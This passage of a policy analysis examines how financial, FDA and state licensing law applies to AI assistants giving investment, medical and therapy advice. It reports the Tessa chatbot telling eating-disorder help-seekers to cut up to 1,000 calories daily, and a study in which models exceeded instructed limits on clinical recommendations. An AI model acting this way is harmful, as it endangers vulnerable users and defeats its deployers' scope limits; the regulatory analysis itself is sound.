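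The SEC has proposed no replacement. Chairman Atkins, speaking for himself and not for the commission, said in May that AI does not require an entirely new regime and that firms are responsible for "the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, 2026). Brian Daly, who heads the division that oversees advisers and funds, has spoken more openly about what is unsettled. Cadwalader's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue* (2026) reports that Daly imagined a fund offering an agent that answers investors' questions in plain English, and asked whether the model would count as marketing or need to register as an adviser. He called such questions "solvable" and invited firms to bring proposals.

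Daly has set one limit, in a speech rather than a rule. In January, he said that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). By October, the message to advisers was to proceed without guidance, according to the headline of theprofessions.cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

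### Britain and the EU

The test in British law is slightly more precise. An authorised firm gives regulated investment advice only when it makes a personal recommendation. The recommendation must concern a particular investment and either be presented as suitable for the customer or be based on the customer's circumstances. Anything less is guidance. Under this test, turn 4 is guidance because it names no investment, and turn 7 is almost certainly advice.

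Companies without authorisation face a wider definition, which covers advice on the merits of buying a particular investment even if the advice is not tailored to anyone. So, on paper, a general-purpose chatbot's output can count as regulated advice more easily than that of a bank's assistant. An exclusion for newspapers and regularly updated information services resembles the one in *Lowe*, and it suits a private chat about as poorly.

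Only about 9% of British adults receive regulated financial advice in a year, and firms had been wary of offering anything close to it. In April 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a middle category called targeted support. A firm defines groups of similar customers, such as people with large amounts of cash they don't need soon, and prepares a suggestion for each group. An authorised firm with the right permission can then make that suggestion to customers in that group without fully assessing their circumstances.

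Targeted support suits a scripted system better than a generative agent, because the firm can write and check every suggestion beforehand. An agent could still talk to customers, provided it only placed them in groups and delivered the prepared text. If the customer mentions the roof, an agent that adjusts the suggestion for it has probably made a personal recommendation, while one that ignores it gives worse help than it could. The sensible course is to withhold the suggestion and pass the customer to an adviser.

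The FCA has avoided new rules for AI itself. *Advice Without an Adviser* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned and published in July. The review found that 11 million British adults were open to AI that makes financial decisions within limits they set. It relied on existing duties, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and did not call for AI-specific regulation or changes to what the FCA regulates. The FCA also runs a programme that lets firms test AI with real customers while FCA staff observe.

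The European Securities and Markets Authority took a similar position in a May 2024 statement. It reminded investment firms that their management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and that the duties to act in clients' best interests and assess suitability still apply. It also warned that employees might be using public chatbots without their managers' knowledge. Like FINRA's reminder a few weeks later, the statement did not change the underlying rules.

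One of those rules does help with the twelve turns. Before a retail client acts on investment advice, an EU firm must give the client a written statement of what it advised and how the advice meets the client's objectives and circumstances. A broker's agent would have to produce the statement before turn 12, and a statement that mentioned both the roof and the $80,000 would expose the problem while the customer could still cancel. The US regulation has no equivalent for individual recommendations. The EU rule still depends on someone recognising that advice has occurred, but it requires a pause that an examiner can find.

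### How good the answers are

Tests of chatbots on money questions have had mixed results, and most of the published ones used models that have since been replaced. In late 2025, Which?, a British consumer group, asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel, and had experts score the replies. Perplexity scored highest at 71%, ChatGPT scored 64%, and Meta AI scored lowest at 55%. One question deliberately misstated the annual allowance for a tax-free savings account as £25,000, when the limit is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules.

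Language models have done better in portfolio tests. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2024), Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to build portfolios for 64 invented investors who differed in traits such as risk tolerance, home country and experience. The models generally accounted for those differences, and their portfolios' past returns roughly matched those of professionally managed benchmarks. But the researchers gave each model a complete investor profile, and most of the problems in the twelve turns come from how the assistant obtains one.

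Takayanagi and colleagues tested that step in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study with 64 participants. The models often matched human advisers at drawing out preferences but struggled when a person's wishes conflicted, such as wanting to invest everything but also needing money for a roof. A model that misjudged someone's preferences could steer them towards unsuitable assets. Participants also judged the advice poorly, trusting an extroverted adviser more and being more satisfied with it even though its advice was worse. The study is too small to show how common the models' mistakes are among real investors, and current models would probably make fewer of them. The finding about trust is more lasting, because making a model better and more charming does not make its users better at spotting errors.

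### Whether existing duties are enough

There is a good case for leaving the law alone for regulated firms. A broker that runs its own assistant already owes a duty of care, and it cannot disclaim that duty or blame the software. Without any new rule, the broker can make the assistant complete the customer's profile before naming a fund, or check the order against everything the customer said. The broker lacks an assurance that regulators will look at the whole conversation, but FINRA could provide one in a notice without amending any rules.

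The same defenders can point out that going further would hurt people who cannot afford an adviser. If every tailored answer about money made an AI company an investment adviser, the company's easiest response would be to refuse such questions. Those people would lose a source of often decent help, and some would turn to social media instead.

Brinsa disagrees, arguing that the assistant people would trust with their money has no licence, owes them no duty of care and is not covered by any complaints process. Existing duties cannot be enough when the company providing the assistant has none. The split conversation is the most serious example, because a customer who places an order through a registered broker could reasonably assume that somebody had checked it. NASD's old principle that a disclaimer cannot undo a recommendation does not help, because the broker is disclaiming another company's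 advice.

The broker is badly placed to do the checking. FINRA's rules require it to know the essential facts about each customer, but the customer told the agent about the roof, not the broker. A regulator could instead treat a company as an adviser if its agent both tailors suggestions about particular securities and can place the order. This test would not cover ordinary questions, and an examiner could verify it by checking whether the agent is connected to a brokerage account. It would not protect a user who copies the agent's suggestion into a broker's website by hand.

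## Medical software defined by one intended use and a testable set of outputs

A company that makes medical software takes on its main duties before the software has answered anybody, earlier than a broker does, because those duties depend on what the company intends the software to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, reviews the riskier devices before companies may sell them. For software, this review has relied on two assumptions that don't hold for a chatbot that will discuss anything: that the maker can state the program's use in a sentence or two, and that a tester can find out in advance how well the program serves that use.

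### What makes software a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an article is a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile explain in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA can look beyond the maker's stated intent and infer intent from the product's design, how the company distributes it, and what the company knows about how customers use it.

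The FDA places each device in one of three classes. Low-risk products in Class I, such as bandages, rarely need review. The maker of a moderate-risk product in Class II usually files a 510(k) to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of a high-risk product in Class III generally has to prove safety and effectiveness with clinical evidence.

In December 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a device, including certain tools that support clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on these tools. A function is exempt if it meets four criteria:

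- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

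Because the recommendations must go to a professional, a tool for patients or their families cannot use this exemption. It may still avoid review under the FDA's policy on general wellness products, which encourage habits such as exercise and sleep. Such a product must not be invasive, implanted or unsafe, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. It also must not provide continuing alerts or monitoring to manage a disease, according to Mondaq's *Digital Health Policy*. In 2024 the sensor maker Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that turns users' data into personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no submission to the FDA, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported.

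### Why locked software can be tested once

Locked software does not change after its maker has tested it, and it always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose a calculator recommends an insulin dose from two whole numbers, an average glucose reading between 40 and 400 and a current dose between 0 and 100 units. It has 361 × 101 = 36,461 possible inputs, and a computer can check every answer in seconds.

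Locked software that checks brain scans for bleeding has one task, so a test on a sample of scans can measure its accuracy even though nobody can list every possible scan. If it finds 460 of the 500 bleeds in a test, it catches 92%, and the true rate probably lies between 89% and 94%. Next year's rate should be similar if the patients and scanners resemble those in the test.

Updates complicate this, because a significant change to a cleared device can require a new submission. A predetermined change control plan covers changes that the maker can foresee. It describes the changes and how the maker will test them, and the FDA reviews it together with the device. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

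The insulin app UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, has such a plan. Patients with type 2 diabetes report their glucose readings by voice or text, and the app tells them how to adjust their insulin within limits their doctor has set. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the changes UpDoc may make, including new default glucose ranges, more insulin products, more languages and new ways to enter data. Each change must pass every automated test, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic. According to the FDA's clearance letter, changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

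UpDoc can promise a 100% pass rate because the tester knows the right dose for every input. If a patient asks why they feel dizzy, there are many acceptable replies and no complete list of them. A change plan for that conversation would need a lower pass mark, and somebody would have to decide which failures were tolerable.

### One answer from five products

Suppose someone types that they have a painful band of blisters on one side of the chest, and the software replies that they have shingles and should start an antiviral drug within three days. Five products built on the same AI model could give this answer, and the FDA would treat them differently.

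| Who offers the product | What the maker says it is for | Status of the shingles answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI company, to the public | General help, not diagnosis | Outside FDA review in practice |
| App maker, to patients | Identifying rashes | Device function |
| Software company, to doctors, with two alternatives and reasons | Supporting diagnosis | Exempt if it meets all four criteria |
| Software company, to doctors, with no alternatives | Supporting diagnosis | Device function, but the FDA may choose not to enforce |
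| Wellness company, to the public | Better sleep | Outside the wellness policy |

The general chatbot and the rash app give a patient the same advice, but only the app's maker has to show the FDA that the advice is usually right. The wellness company's problem is that a generative agent will discuss whatever its user brings up and could diagnose shingles, which a scripted sleep program cannot do because nobody wrote that reply.

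In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its advisory committee on digital health, the FDA wrote that uncertainty about the limits of a device's output can make it hard to confirm the bounds of its intended use. Without a well-defined use, the agency may struggle to decide which risk class and requirements apply.

Martin and Peile argue that a general chatbot's disclaimer should not protect its maker. Their example is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records they upload. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Martin and Peile reply that OpenAI knows people routinely ask its chatbot about their health, that any lack of restrictions to stop ChatGPT Health from diagnosing them is a design choice, and that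 both are evidence of intended use.

A company's knowledge of what its customers do is not enough to establish intended use, since a search company also knows that people look up symptoms. The product's design is stronger evidence. A product that reads one person's medical records and fits its answers to them differs from a search engine in a way that an FDA reviewer can check. However, a test based on records would not cover someone who types the same symptoms into an ordinary chatbot. A test broad enough to cover that conversation could lead AI companies to refuse health questions, just as a broad definition of investment advice could lead them to refuse questions about money.

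European law gives the maker's own statements even more weight, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's intended purpose by its label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Stated purpose and actual use differ there too. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that general-purpose models carry warnings against clinical use while the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions, and that existing models probably do not meet device regulations.

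### Telling a model to stay within the exemption

A company could try to keep its chatbot exempt by instructing it to behave like exempt software. In a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, Gary Weissman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues tested this approach on two language models by simulating how a clinician might use them. According to *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, an account from Weissman's own research institute, Penn LDI, the models gave the kind of decision support that would make them devices even when told not to, most often in simulated emergencies.

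Results from two models from 2025 or earlier cannot show how often today's products would do this, and a company can add filters that check each reply before anyone sees it. But the study undermines the idea that a maker can fix a model's intended use by writing it into the instructions. It also weakens Martin and Peile's position a little, because the restrictions they want are harder to build than they may appear.

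The emergencies also suggest a flaw in the criteria. If a nurse describes a patient whose throat is swelling after a bee sting, the best reply is to inject adrenaline immediately. A list of alternatives with the evidence for each would be worse for the patient, but closer to what the FDA then defined as exempt software.

### The guidance of January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance classed software as a device if it gave a clinician "a single, specific, selected output or solution" rather than a list of options. The agency replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. Under the new policy, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion "if only one option is clinically appropriate" and the function otherwise meets the criteria. The adrenaline reply would probably qualify.

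Law firms have described this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) concludes that software with a single recommendation can now be exempt, whereas JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* points out that it may still be a device for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. The second reading fits the guidance better, because the FDA still says that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the criterion on recommendations. The difference matters less in practice than it would in telephone law, because private parties cannot sue to enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The main risk for a company that relies on the FDA's decision not to enforce is that the FDA will reverse it.

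It is harder to decide when only one option is appropriate. The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes, or explain how it would judge this, according to the National Law Review. In the shingles example, "an antiviral" might be the only appropriate treatment, but doctors commonly choose among three antiviral drugs. An answer that names one of them would be more useful but could fall outside the policy.

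The maker of a scripted system can check before sale whether it stays within the policy by having doctors review each recommendation on its list. A generative agent may offer three options to one doctor but only one to another who types "just tell me which". Whether it stays within the policy then depends on the user's wording, so the maker cannot check that in advance.

The new guidance also dropped two reasons for treating software as a device. One was automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. The other was use in urgent decisions, but the National Law Review found a passage, perhaps left in by mistake, that still excludes software for time-critical decisions. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* adds that some of the FDA's new examples may affect language models that summarise records.

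The criterion about reviewing the basis for a recommendation has always been difficult. The FDA Law Blog called the disclosures it seemed to require under the 2022 guidance "virtually impossible to meet". A generative agent can easily satisfy the criterion formally, since it can write plausible reasons for any answer, but those reasons may not reflect how it reached the answer. A doctor can still judge the recommendation by looking up the guideline the agent cites, and that may be all Congress wanted. But a doctor with two minutes per patient will often skip that step, which is the problem the FDA was addressing when it considered automation bias.

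None of this changed the position of patients, whose tools cannot use the exemption, or of general chatbots.

### A grid for risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. On its page for the paper, the FDA says that the document is not guidance and does not propose any change in policy. The paper is still the agency's first broad account of how it might regulate these products.

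The paper starts with risk. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reduces the framework to two questions, what the function is doing and how serious the consequences could be if its output is wrong. The answers give a position on a grid with two axes. One axis has four levels of activity:

- Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
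- Information that directs action, such as urging someone to seek emergency care.
- Action that a clinician supervises.
- Fully autonomous action.

The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reports several of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although it is only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

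UpDoc fairly clearly belongs towards the severe end because it directs action by telling patients what dose to take, and too much insulin can kill. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, its language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. But errors in the conversation can still affect the dose. Suppose such an app averages three morning readings and raises the dose if the average exceeds 130. A patient's readings are 118, 115 and 121, which average 118. If the model records "one eighteen" as 180, the average becomes 139, and the algorithm raises the dose because it applies its rule correctly to a wrong number. Reading each number back to the patient would catch most such mistakes.

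The rash app's position on the grid changes during a conversation. Explaining what shingles is gives non-directive information, and a small error would do little harm. Telling the user that they have shingles and need treatment within three days directs action. If the user then mentions that the rash has spread to one eye, a wrong answer could lead to loss of sight.

The FDA suggests judging a conversation by the course it could realistically take. For the rash app, this would mean testing it on the eye even if most users never mention one. This approach also avoids the difficulty in the twelve-turn investment conversation, because nobody has to find the turn at which the duty began. The FDA would not let makers lower a device's rating by adding a phrase such as "talk to your doctor", much as brokers cannot undo a recommendation with a disclaimer. A patient-facing function may rank higher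 than the same function for doctors, because patients are less able to spot an error. Excessive caution also counts against a device, since sending everyone to the emergency department is harmful.

As Covington points out, the paper does not address when a generative function is a device, so the general chatbot that gave the same shingles answer might never be placed on the grid. It is also unclear how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, which still determine what a maker must file.

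### Examining software like a doctor

Medical schools and licensing boards test a doctor's knowledge and judgment on a sample of cases, watch the doctor work under supervision and check again later. The FDA is considering a similar competency assessment for generative devices, because they have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. It would assess the finished product rather than the underlying AI model by itself.

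The assessment would begin with benchmarks, large sets of test cases outside clinical care. Innolitics lists ten areas they might cover. For the rash app, one set of cases would check whether it recognises an emergency such as shingles near the eye. Others would check whether it expresses uncertainty, asks the right questions, stays on topic despite attempts to divert it and gives consistent answers when people phrase the same complaint differently. For agents that take actions, the FDA would add tests of planning and whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

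These tests would produce a lot of text to grade. Suppose the rash app's maker writes 200 cases for each of nine areas and runs each case five times. At five minutes a reply, doctors would need 750 hours to grade the 9,000 replies. The FDA therefore allows for another language model to do the grading, if it is as independent of the maker and the model's developer as a human expert would have to be. Doctors could then check a sample of 900 replies in 75 hours. This works only if the grading model does not make the same mistakes as the app, and there is a real risk that it will when both have learned from similar text.

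After the benchmarks comes clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five methods:

- testing the device on past patients' data
- running it beside normal care without showing anyone its answers
- having it talk to trained actors
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- conducting a prospective study

A low-risk device might not need a prospective study. When no single answer is correct, the standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician.

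The comparison with doctors helps with the size of the problem but less with its stability. A hospital can learn something lasting from a doctor's exam result because the doctor will be much the same person next month, but a device maker that rents its model from another company may find it has changed overnight. Public test questions may also have been in the model's training data, so a good score could reflect memory. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, raises a more basic objection. Makers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the device should do, and the FDA's paper does not explain how to write one for a product whose outputs vary. She thinks that question should arguably come first.

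To learn more about rented models, the FDA suggests foundation model device master files. A foundation model is a general model that other companies build products on. Its developer could confidentially give the FDA details such as the model's training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to how the FDA learns about a drug's gel capsule from a manufacturer that wants to keep its recipe secret (quoted in MedTech Dive). The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

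Filing would be voluntary, and the paper concedes that developers have limited incentive to disclose. A capsule manufacturer depends on drug companies for its sales, but a large AI company may earn very little from medical devices.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The discussion paper also raises the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for stronger monitoring once patients are using a device. Makers could rerun the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

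Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study done before sale tests only one version of the software on one group of patients, and costs so much that it can bankrupt a company before it earns any revenue. Innolitics would gain business from the change, but its point about versions is sound, especially when a supplier can alter the model without notice.

The rarer a dangerous error is, the harder it is to find through testing or monitoring. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 3,000 conversations before sale has a 74% chance of finding no such case. Once the device handles 50,000 conversations a day, about five patients a day receive dangerous advice. Clinicians who read 200 random conversations a day would find a case about every 50 days, after about 250 patients had received such advice. Automated checks on every conversation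 could find the problem much sooner, and the FDA asks whether supervisory software could do some of this monitoring.

The trade therefore suits devices whose mistakes can be reversed much better than devices whose mistakes can kill. The Paragon Health Institute, a policy group, would concentrate AI-specific surveillance on products that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that, in her experience, vendors do not always keep their products working well after sale.

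A pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), a kind of regulatory sandbox, already tries something similar. It lets participating companies sell their products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. The pilot could show whether companies produce useful evidence under these terms, but its participants are volunteers and will probably be more diligent than companies that are required to join.

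### How many generative devices there are

The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. But UpDoc describes itself as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models.

Whether the two statements can both be true depends on the definition of a generative device. In 2024 the FDA described it as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc's doses do not come from its language model, and the FDA's decision summary never mentions one, referring only to a "Conversation Service". But patients report their readings through that conversation, which looks like part of the app's functionality. If the official count is right, a company can keep a product out of the generative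 category by using the model only for conversation and leaving the medical decision to fixed rules. This is a sensible design, and it allowed the FDA to clear the app with existing methods and no clinical study.

Other companies have avoided the issue by building administrative tools. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," said Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman. The FDA has given a few generative tools breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with the agency and faster review but does not permit sale. Two of these tools interpret chest X-rays and draft reports.

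Patients, health care providers and device companies submitted hundreds of comments on the discussion paper before the comment period closed on 19 October (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech*). Provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their request conflicts somewhat with the decision-support exemption, which relies on the doctor to check the software. By early December the FDA had apparently issued no draft guidance. Its main guidance on AI devices in general came several years after its 2019 discussion paper on them.

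### Whether the FDA has the authority

The agency's page for the discussion paper explicitly leaves open whether the paper's ideas fit within existing law, and the answer differs by idea.

For general chatbots, the dispute is mostly about whether the FDA is willing to regulate them. MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview, while Martin and Peile think that some are already devices and that the FDA should be obliged to act. They have a respectable argument that it may act, because intended use has a broad meaning. Their argument that it should have to act is much weaker, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA itself, that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce.

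Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). They have a point about the text, because Congress referred to "recommendations" without requiring a list of options for each patient. Since the *Loper Bright* decision, a court would interpret that word for itself. If it agreed with the critics, the FDA could no longer limit the exemption for single answers to cases where only one option is appropriate.

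Lenz thinks the suggestions for design and review before sale fit the FDA's existing processes, but that those for monitoring may need new authority. Current quality rules require makers to verify a device again when they change its design, but a generative device can drift without any deliberate change. She adds that the FDA has said before that later data could make up for uncertainty at the time of approval, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice. The FDA has even less power over the companies that supply foundation models, since it says these models are generally not intended as devices. This helps explain why the master files would be voluntary.

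The FDA may not wait for Congress, since it accepted change control plans product by product for years before they appeared in a statute. It could do the same with monitoring by clearing a device whose maker has promised to rerun its tests every month. The maker would have little reason to challenge a condition that got its product to market sooner, so a court might never decide whether the FDA had the power to impose it.

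## Medical and therapy advice from a speaker who cannot hold a licence

The FDA regulates medical products, and the states decide who may treat patients. Each state defines what counts as practising medicine, psychology or counselling, and reserves that work for people who hold a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's lawsuit against a chatbot company, *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), quotes a typical statute that makes it unlawful "for any person" to practise medicine without a valid licence.

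### What a licence assumes

A licence lets the state hold a clinician responsible. A board can suspend or revoke the licence, and prosecutors can charge someone who practises without one. An injured patient can sue for malpractice, and the court compares the treatment with what a reasonably careful member of the same profession would have done. These measures all assume a person who has trained, belongs to a profession and would suffer from losing a livelihood.

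Like the investment newsletters in *Lowe*, medical books are impersonal, and their authors need no licence. Courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers liable. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its mushroom guide.

Like a clinician and unlike a book, a generative agent fits its advice to one person's symptoms. But no licensing board can examine its training in the usual way, and the agent has no livelihood to lose. The FDA's idea of testing software much as boards test doctors would assess the product but would not make it a member of a profession.

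A state can act against the company instead, but the company cannot fix the violation by getting a licence, because boards license individuals and many states forbid ordinary companies to practise medicine even through doctors they employ. The company would need a licensed person to decide on every reply, which is as impractical as it was for brokers. Sanctions against a company can protect more people, however, since withdrawing a bad chatbot protects everyone who uses it, whereas suspending a bad doctor protects only that doctor's patients.

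### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a chatbot called Tessa on its website to help people at risk of an eating disorder. Tessa was originally scripted. Its program was eight ten-minute conversations adapted from an older online course in cognitive behavioural therapy, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, a study of a similar chatbot. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of refining Tessa.

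Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues tested this version in a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a Chatbot for Eating Disorders Prevention* (2022). They assigned 700 American women at high risk of an eating disorder either to Tessa or to a waiting list. Women who used Tessa had a larger drop in concern about their weight and shape, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months, which means the average user improved more than about 58% of the waiting list. Users also had roughly twice the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder. The benefit was small but useful for something so cheap. However, a waiting list is easy to improve on, and the trial cannot show that Tessa was better than a good leaflet.

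In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added what its chief executive called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new replies (NPR, 2023). Tessa kept its name, its place on the website and its reputation as a tested program. In late May 2023, news articles reported that NEDA was replacing its human helpline with Tessa. NEDA had closed the helpline, but its chief executive, Liz Thompson, denied that Tessa was a replacement (Wall Street Journal, reproduced in the AI Incident Database). The articles drew people to the site, where many asked Tessa about weight loss. It told some of them to cut up to 1,000 calories a day, Futurism reported. NEDA took it offline within days.

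Thompson said Cass had not consulted NEDA about the upgrade. Cass's chief executive said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract (NPR). Either way, neither organisation was required to repeat the trial, because the version the researchers had studied had no licence or approval attached to it.

The trial had measured the effect of particular sentences in a particular order, and none of the 700 women had seen the new ones. Even a repeat of the trial would have given weaker assurance about the generative version than the original gave about the script. If all 350 or so women in the Tessa group had finished eight conversations, the researchers would have had about 2,800 to examine. Even if none contained a harmful reply, the true rate could still have been as high as one in about 930 conversations.

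The dieting advice was also hard to recognise as dangerous. Cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day is close to what a doctor might tell a patient with obesity, so a filter for medically outrageous statements could have let it through. It was harmful because the chatbot's users were seeking help with eating disorders. Fitzsimmons-Craft was right when she told NPR that the original chatbot, which she had built, "couldn't go off the rails".

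### Four state laws

States have since responded in different ways. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having bans by November 2026. The laws of Illinois, Nevada, California and Utah show how much depends on the definition.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy means services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". A licensed therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, and must approve any treatment plan the AI drafts. The regulator can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation.

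The Act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Peer support has to come from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or recovery, and religious counselling from clergy or other religious leaders. A recovering alcoholic may therefore encourage another one without a licence, but a chatbot that offers the same encouragement cannot use that exemption. The assumption of a human speaker seems deliberate, or at least fits the exemption's purpose. The Act also excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional, so on a literal reading it stops psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which looks accidental.

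Under Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, in force since July 2025, a company may not offer an AI system that it has specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The company also may not suggest that its system can provide such care or that a character in it is a therapist. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. Licensed providers may use AI for administrative work.

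California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, restricts claims about credentials but not the advice itself. State law already prohibited unlicensed people from using titles and phrases that imply a health care licence. The bill extends those prohibitions to companies that develop or deploy AI, whether the words appear in advertising or in the system's replies, and lets the relevant licensing board enforce them. It also prohibits an AI system from implying that a licensed human is providing its advice.

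Utah's House Bill 452, in force since May 2025, permits mental health chatbots but requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI before first use, again after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell users' identifiable health information. The law covers generative systems that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the company presents the system as therapy or a reasonable person would believe that it provides therapy. It excludes systems that give only scripted output, such as guided meditations.

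The table applies these laws to five cases. Some of the answers are guesses, since courts have said little about any of the laws.

| Case | Illinois | Nevada | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa as the researchers tested it | Unclear, may be self-help material | Unclear | Allowed | Outside the law, because scripted |
| Tessa after the upgrade | Probably banned | Probably banned | Allowed | Allowed with disclosure if users would take it for therapy |
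| General chatbot that comforts a user | Unclear | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably outside the law |
| Character that claims to be a licensed psychiatrist | Probably banned | Banned | Banned | Must disclose that it is AI |
| Therapist's own chatbot, which talks to clients between sessions | Banned | Banned | Allowed if it claims no licence | Allowed with disclosure |

Of the four, only Utah clearly distinguishes between the two versions of Tessa. Under its definition, the upgrade would have brought new duties at the point where the evidence stopped applying. But those duties would not have prevented the dieting advice, because telling users that Tessa was AI would not have made its replies safer.

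### Therapy and supportive talk

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they cannot sleep and keep thinking they ruined their marriage. The chatbot might say that this sounds painful and ask what happened, as a friend would. It might ask what they would tell a friend who had the same thought. That is a standard technique in cognitive therapy, but people with no training use it too. Or it might say that the symptoms suggest depression and propose an exercise for every evening of the week, which is treatment by almost any definition.

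The words alone do not settle whether the middle reply is therapy. With human speakers, the setting usually settled the question, because a therapist has an office, a title, appointments and a fee. Illinois's definition of therapeutic communication covers empathy and reassurance only "in a clinical or professional setting", but that definition governs what licensed therapists may delegate to AI. The general ban uses the definition of therapy services, which has no such limit and depends on the purpose of the service. That definition includes the broad word "improve", so a company that advertises a chatbot as good for users' mood may be offering therapy, while one that doesn't mention mood may not be, even if users have the same conversations with both.

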